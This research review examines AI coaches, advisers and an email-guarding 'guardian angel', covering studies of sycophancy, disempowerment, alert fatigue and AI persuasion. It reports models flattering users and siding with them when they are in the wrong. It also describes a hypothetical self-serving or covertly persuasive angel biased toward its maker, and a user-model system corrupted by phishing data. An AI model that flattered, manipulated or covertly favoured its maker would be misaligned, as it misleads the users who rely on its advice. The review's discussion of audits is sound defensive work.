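An older field experiment suggests that the benefit depends on the user. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4 mentor on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. The mentor made no difference on average. Owners who had been doing well did at least 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling did roughly 8 to 10% worse, possibly because they asked about harder problems. Models have improved a great deal since then, but people still have to judge which advice fits their case.

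Other trials have found benefits. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the person's leaning. Yet compared with no chat, the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together and raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chat to push people further apart. The new information people got from the chatbot seems to have outweighed its bias.

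In the two studies in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts also ranked AI advice above top-voted Reddit advice for effectiveness and warmth. They preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so a more capable model isn't always a better adviser.

Coaching gives a more modest result. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire on similar topics, or with no help. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no help. People who used the coach clearly reported more progress than those with no help, but their small lead over the questionnaire group could easily be due to chance.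 The coach did make people feel more accountable for their goals. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot's guidance made goals more specific and plans better, and that feedback improved them further.

### Getting a coach to push back

Forethought's coach sometimes has to disagree with its user, but language models tend to agree with or flatter their users, which is called sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Even when Reddit users had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

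In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic AI or a franker one. Those with the sycophantic AI felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. *Science* published the research in March 2026. Cheng told HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) that AI advice doesn't give people "tough love" by default.

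This is compatible with the more positive findings of Conlon and Schwardmann, who compared a sycophantic AI with no AI, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with a franker one. In a quarrel, the AI also gets only one side of the story. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated an even more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, so users may like roughly the amount of agreement they already get.

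Telling an AI coach to be less agreeable may not work. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts from a trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly the same questions in a form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the agent was told to keep replies short, avoid being overly agreeable and ask gently challenging questions. It mostly kept to the length limit, but it praised or reassured people in 52% of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%, or about once every five or six sessions.

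People who used the agent were slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than those who filled in the form, though also more flexible. Surprisingly, the praise had no measurable link to any of these outcomes. People whom the agent pressed most often to choose had the most doubt. Their doubt may have caused some of the pressing, because the agent asked again when people hesitated, although the analysis accounted for their initial doubt. More doubt can also be good. If Ana is about to accept a job for poor reasons, a useful coach should make her less sure.

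Builders of Ana's coach should define "push back" as something a person can count, such as one objection per session that Ana hasn't raised herself, and then read the transcripts. The coach could ask her for a decision once and accept "not yet" as an answer. Builders should also compare the coach with a written questionnaire, which costs almost nothing to run.

Forethought also warns that people who would gain most from reflection may be the least open to it, and it is especially concerned about leaders in governments and AI laboratories.

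### Why inform people rather than decide for them

A tool that knew Ana well enough to brief her might decide for her instead. Forethought thinks it is often better to inform people, because handing too many decisions to AI risks the gradual disempowerment of humanity. In this scenario, described by Kulveit and colleagues in 2025, AI systems outcompete people in one role after another across the economy and culture. As the economy and culture come to depend less on people, people could lose the ability to keep them in line with human values, even without any single disastrous decision.

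Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of them at Anthropic, looked for early signs of a related problem in individuals by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, they count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In Ana's case, an assistant might convince her that a failing employer is sound, talk her into ranking ambition above family, or write her a resignation letter that she later regrets sending.

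Severe potential for disempowerment most often involved false beliefs, and this appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Their share of that set seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't determine why. The study mostly measured potential harm, but some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me".

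Dependence can also grow when the advice is harmless. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Afterwards, people whose AI had no personal information, or only memories of earlier chats, were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose AI had a profile from a long survey remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts. This is mildly encouraging for an AI coach that has a psychological map of its user, though the study lasted only five days.

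Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Epistemic Risks* that handing thinking over to AI may weaken people's own reasoning. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill need not matter in itself, giving the example of people who use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. It matters more if Ana loses the ability to tell what she wants, because she needs that ability to judge whether the coach is any good.

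Ana isn't racing anyone to decide about her job, so she has time to read the brief and sleep on it. A company bidding for a contract may stop reading its briefs if a rival's AI can decide nearly as well in seconds, just as competition led the two AI companies to release their models without further tests.

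## Always-on warnings and the trust they require

Forethought's guardian angel is for moments when people don't stop to use a briefing or a coach. It runs on top of the user's mail, chat, documents and phone. Forethought suggests starting with something much smaller, a Gmail or Outlook plug-in that guards against heated emails.

Suppose Ana took the job. Three months later, late one night, she reads a message from a senior colleague, Marc, blaming her for a missed deadline. She types four angry lines in reply, copies the whole department and is about to press Send.

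### From a half-written email to a warning

The guard first needs context, which on Forethought's list includes recent keystrokes and chats, changes to documents, the recipients of a message, existing relationships, calendar pressure and earlier commitments. In Ana's case, useful context would include her promise to give Marc the figures by Tuesday and their meeting at nine the next morning. A simple tone checker would have only the four lines, and might treat them the same way it would treat a joke between old friends.

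Two sets of detectors then check this material. One looks for risks, such as ethical, legal, financial and interpersonal problems or a breach of privacy. The other looks for "hot states" such as fatigue, hurry or emotional upset, when the user may be in no condition to decide. Both matter, because if Ana wrote a blunt email at ten in the morning, after three drafts, she probably means to send it.

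The guard's response depends on how serious the problem seems. It can do nothing, show a small visual cue that Ana can open or ignore, ask whether the whole department needs to see the email, or give an explicit warning with reasons. It can also alert someone she trusts if she has turned that option on. It should make alternatives easy, such as a calmer rewrite or holding the email until morning, and Ana can argue with it if none of them gets her what she wants.

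*PRISM* (2026), a paper on proactive AI agents, assumes that false alarms and missed warnings do different amounts of harm. A false alarm erodes trust and adds to the user's mental load, while a miss loses the chance to help in time. In a simplified version, let *p* be the chance that Ana would regret the email, and assume that a warning would stop her. The guard should speak if *p* times the harm of a miss is greater than (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the guard should speak whenever *p* is above about 5%. If both are equally harmful, it should speak only when *p* is above 50%. PRISM's agent also estimates whether the user would accept help, and thinks for longer only when the decision is close.

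### How often the warning is right

Forethought thinks nothing in this design is obviously infeasible, though building it would be a major software project and running it might be expensive. It expects guardian angels will need to be highly reliable before people tolerate having them on.

An invented example shows how reliable an always-on detector would need to be for people to trust its warnings. Ana takes 200 actions a day on her devices and would later regret 2 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the regrettable actions gives her 1.8 correct warnings a day on average. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 198 actions, it adds 9.9 false alarms, and only about 15% of its warnings are right. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% raises that share to about 65%.

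| Regrettable actions caught | Other actions wrongly flagged | Warnings a day | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 11.7 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.8 | 65% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 1.4 | 86% |

The cautious detector in the last row misses far more regrettable actions than the noisy one in the first, but it could still be more useful. If Ana heeds 80% of the cautious detector's warnings and only 20% of the noisy one's, the cautious detector prevents 0.96 regrettable actions a day and the noisy one prevents 0.36.

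Forethought cares most about rare, disastrous mistakes, which are harder to flag reliably. If one action in 2,000 would be disastrous, and a detector catches 90% of disasters but wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else, only about 8% of its warnings will be correct. They may still be worth having because a disaster does so much harm, but only if the user keeps reading them after many false alarms.

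### Doctors who click past alerts

Hospitals have had this problem for decades. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, wrong doses and drugs that interact badly. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of these overrides appropriate. All five studies that looked for harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

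False alarms can also lead people to ignore useful warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how doctors can get into the habit of overriding alerts and miss ones that could have prevented harm.

But doctors can override a warning and still act on it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reason, given in a third of cases, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. Ana might likewise send her email but take the department out of copy, so a guard that learns from her responses shouldn't count that warning as a failure.

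Doctors pay more attention when an alert tells them something specific that they didn't know. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient's record showed earlier use of such a painkiller, and only about 4% otherwise. Presumably they thought that patients who had already taken the drug safely could do so again. If that reasoning is sound, better context could remove many unwelcome warnings.

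The timing of warnings also matters. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten people who tried an AI helper for a game disliked its unprompted interruptions, but they rarely objected to the content of its help. One complained that the helper commented on every change before they had finished. An email guard could avoid this by waiting until the user presses Send.

### When Twitter asked people to reconsider

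Twitter built something close to a heated-email guard five years before Forethought's sketch. In early 2021, users who tried to post a reply that an algorithm rated as offensive saw a prompt that let them edit it, delete it or post it anyway. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), who all worked for Twitter at the time, reported a six-week randomised trial of the prompt with 219,052 users in *Reconsidering Tweets*.

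People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revisions, 37 were less offensive than the original, 60 were about as offensive and 3 were more offensive. Some people had only put asterisks into a swear word. About one prompt in six led someone to cancel a reply or tone it down. Users who could receive prompts sent 6% fewer offensive replies than the control group, but not fewer replies in total. As people received more prompts, they became more likely to send the reply unchanged.

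When Twitter had people label a sample of the replies its algorithm would flag, they judged 95% of them toxic. But most writers who received a prompt sent their replies anyway, and some of them surely meant what they wrote. A guardian angel has the harder task of predicting what the writer will regret, and tone alone isn't enough to predict that.

Katsaros and colleagues tried to measure regret by counting how many tweets people later deleted. They found no difference, but the test was too weak to settle much. Users deleted about 18 tweets each during the trial, for all sorts of reasons, while the prompts prevented only 0.4 offensive replies per user. Even if users would have later deleted all of those replies, the drop in deletions would have been about as large as the statistical error in the comparison. An email guard could measure regret better by asking Ana on Monday whether she is glad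 she waited.

### Software that reads everything

The guard needs a lot of information about Ana to predict what she will regret. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that turns emails or screenshots into plain statements about a person, each with a confidence score, and revises them as new evidence arrives. Eighteen people fed it their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as accurate, including every statement with the highest confidence score. Most of the error in the confidence scores came from scores that were too low. Confidence scores suit a graded response, because the guard can stay silent when they are low.

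In a second trial, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. It inferred that one might be stressed by unread messages and that another was unhappy at work, and both confirmed it. This is encouraging for hot-state detectors, though the sample was very small. The assistant built on this model offered help too readily, and sometimes suggested a task the person was already finishing.

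The privacy results are less reassuring. Participants said that 7 of 180 statements breached their privacy wishes, despite a filter meant to prevent this. In another case, the system drew on a phishing email and recorded the scammer's bait as one of the user's interests. An attacker could cause this kind of error deliberately, for example by sending Ana messages that lead her guard to treat a fraudulent supplier as a long-standing one.

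All five participants in the second trial were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances. One said, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Two others wanted to keep a version of the tool running afterwards. Some had forgotten it was there, which is convenient for the user, but consent given on the first day then means little by the fifth.

Shaikh and colleagues recommend running such models on the user's own computer or private servers, and Forethought wants the guardian angel to keep its context on the device where possible. This protects Ana from the company that makes the guard, but it does less for Marc, who never agreed to let the guard read his messages. Alerting a trusted person raises a similar problem, because a feature that is kind when it alerts Ana's sister becomes surveillance when her employer has it alert her manager.

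### When AI writes the email

The forum reader who has a language model draft all their mail doesn't need a tone guard. If Ana did the same, her reply to Marc would almost certainly be polite, and a second AI could check it for other mistakes, such as a wrong attachment.

Sending a polite draft can still be a bad idea. If Ana angrily tells her assistant to resign on her behalf, it may write a gracious resignation, and a reviewer that reads only the draft would have no reason to flag it. The reviewer would need evidence that it was nearly midnight and that she had been happy in the job the day before. A reviewer that uses this information is a guardian angel, and it requires the same context and trust.

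Checking is also less reliable if both AIs have the same blind spots. If the first makes a serious mistake in 2% of drafts and the second misses 10% of those mistakes, 0.2% of drafts go out with a serious mistake. If the second is built on the same model and misses half of the mistakes, 1% of drafts do.

### Getting people to use it

Many people won't care enough to look for such a tool. Forethought expects people to use any angel-on-the-shoulder only if they trust it highly, perhaps more than they would need to trust the other technologies in its series. It suggests starting with organisations in finance, law or perhaps healthcare, where mistakes are expensive. A bank could buy a tool that warns of costly trading errors. Such errors are easier to define than regret, and the bank will know within days whether a warning was right. Healthcare looks less promising, since doctors already get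 more alerts than they want.

Another option is a tool that reads an organisation's handbook, policies and reviews of past mistakes, and warns staff who are about to repeat one of those mistakes. One reader of the proposal pointed to the ethics codes and advice helplines of accountants' professional bodies, which could supply standards for a detector. Another reader thought a stand-alone app would struggle, especially if people had to remember to open it. Forethought also favours building the tools into email and other existing software, but this gives a large advantage to the companies that own the software.

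People may also find a guardian angel paternalistic. Forethought proposes describing it as a way of "catching silly mistakes" and avoiding any talk of enhancing human judgement. This is good marketing and probably good design, since few people resent a reminder about a missing attachment. But the description has to be accurate. A tool that tells Ana she is being unkind is judging her conduct, and she should be able to switch that detector off and keep the one for attachments.

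The leaders whose mistakes matter most are the hardest to reach. Forethought's worry that ministers and heads of AI laboratories may be the least open to a reflection coach applies even more to a tool that interrupts them. They also have practical reasons to refuse, since their mail is the most confidential and a guard that reads it would be a valuable target for spies. An employer can install a guard on a trader's computer, but hardly anybody can require a head of government to use one. The best route may be through their staff, who already check drafts and could use a guard without the leader having to admit needing one.

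### Trust that is hard to take back

People adopt tools they trust, and they come to trust tools that many others have adopted. Forethought warns that this can lead to lock-in, where a tool that doesn't deserve trust keeps it because people already rely on it. Somebody with an agenda might build a tool, present it as neutral, and use it to manipulate people. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool will arrive first and that commercial incentives will lead it to promote itself and disparage its rivals.

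A guardian angel seems especially prone to this, because after three years it would have a record of Ana's colleagues, habits and past regrets, and a better rival would have to start without one. Letting her transfer that record to the rival would help.

Forethought proposes making the tools open enough for outsiders to audit. Auditors should be able to examine a tool's internal processes and measure its behaviour, so that people can use evidence to settle disputes about whether it deserves trust. This should also discourage people from building misleading tools. Auditors could test a guardian angel without reading anyone's private mail. They could create a thousand invented users, have each try to make the same rash purchase, and vary only the seller. If the guardian angel warned 40% of those buying from a rival company but 10% of those buying from its own maker, that would show it was biased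 towards its maker.

Audits take time, and a poor tool may win millions of users before anyone finishes auditing it. Forethought wants people to have useful tools early, and accepts that in theory this could conflict with avoiding lock-in. It doubts that waiting would help, since some tool will get the advantage of being first. If the people most worried about lock-in hold back, they may leave that advantage to builders who worry less.

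### Fallen angels and the power to persuade

The harm a manipulative angel could do depends partly on how well AI can change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary people in 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, the AI moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. When it asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, it raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

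Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. People were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

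In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that, unlike the advisors Forethought sketches, covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their support for the policy had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Among participants who had used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved support by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate.

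Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for Forethought, also thinks that AI's advantage in persuasion probably doesn't yet extend outside the lab. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have the technology, so its effects should be visible by now if it worked as well as the experiments suggest.

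This is reassuring about political opinions, but less so about guardian angels. Users invite a guardian angel to interrupt them, so it can bring up a subject itself, and it may detect when they are tired. Its influence also doesn't need to last. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the persuaded donors were no more generous than anyone else when asked again about four and a half months later, but the charity had already received the money. Similarly, a fallen angel that talked Ana into an expensive purchase at midnight would have succeeded even if she regretted it the next morning.

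*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people they were talking to an AI made little difference, whereas telling them the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its estimated effect on all 60 policy issues tested. A guard should therefore disclose any interest its maker has in what the user does next, such as a commission on a sale. A dishonest maker would leave that out, so someone else has to check for such interests.

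*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025), a separate proposal with the same name, describes a personal AI that learns to emulate its user's values, partly to protect the user from other, increasingly powerful AI systems. It might guard Ana against manipulation by warning her that a shopping assistant was hurrying her, or that a friendly stranger's messages followed the pattern of a scam. She would still have to trust it, because a compromised AI could withhold the very warnings she needed.
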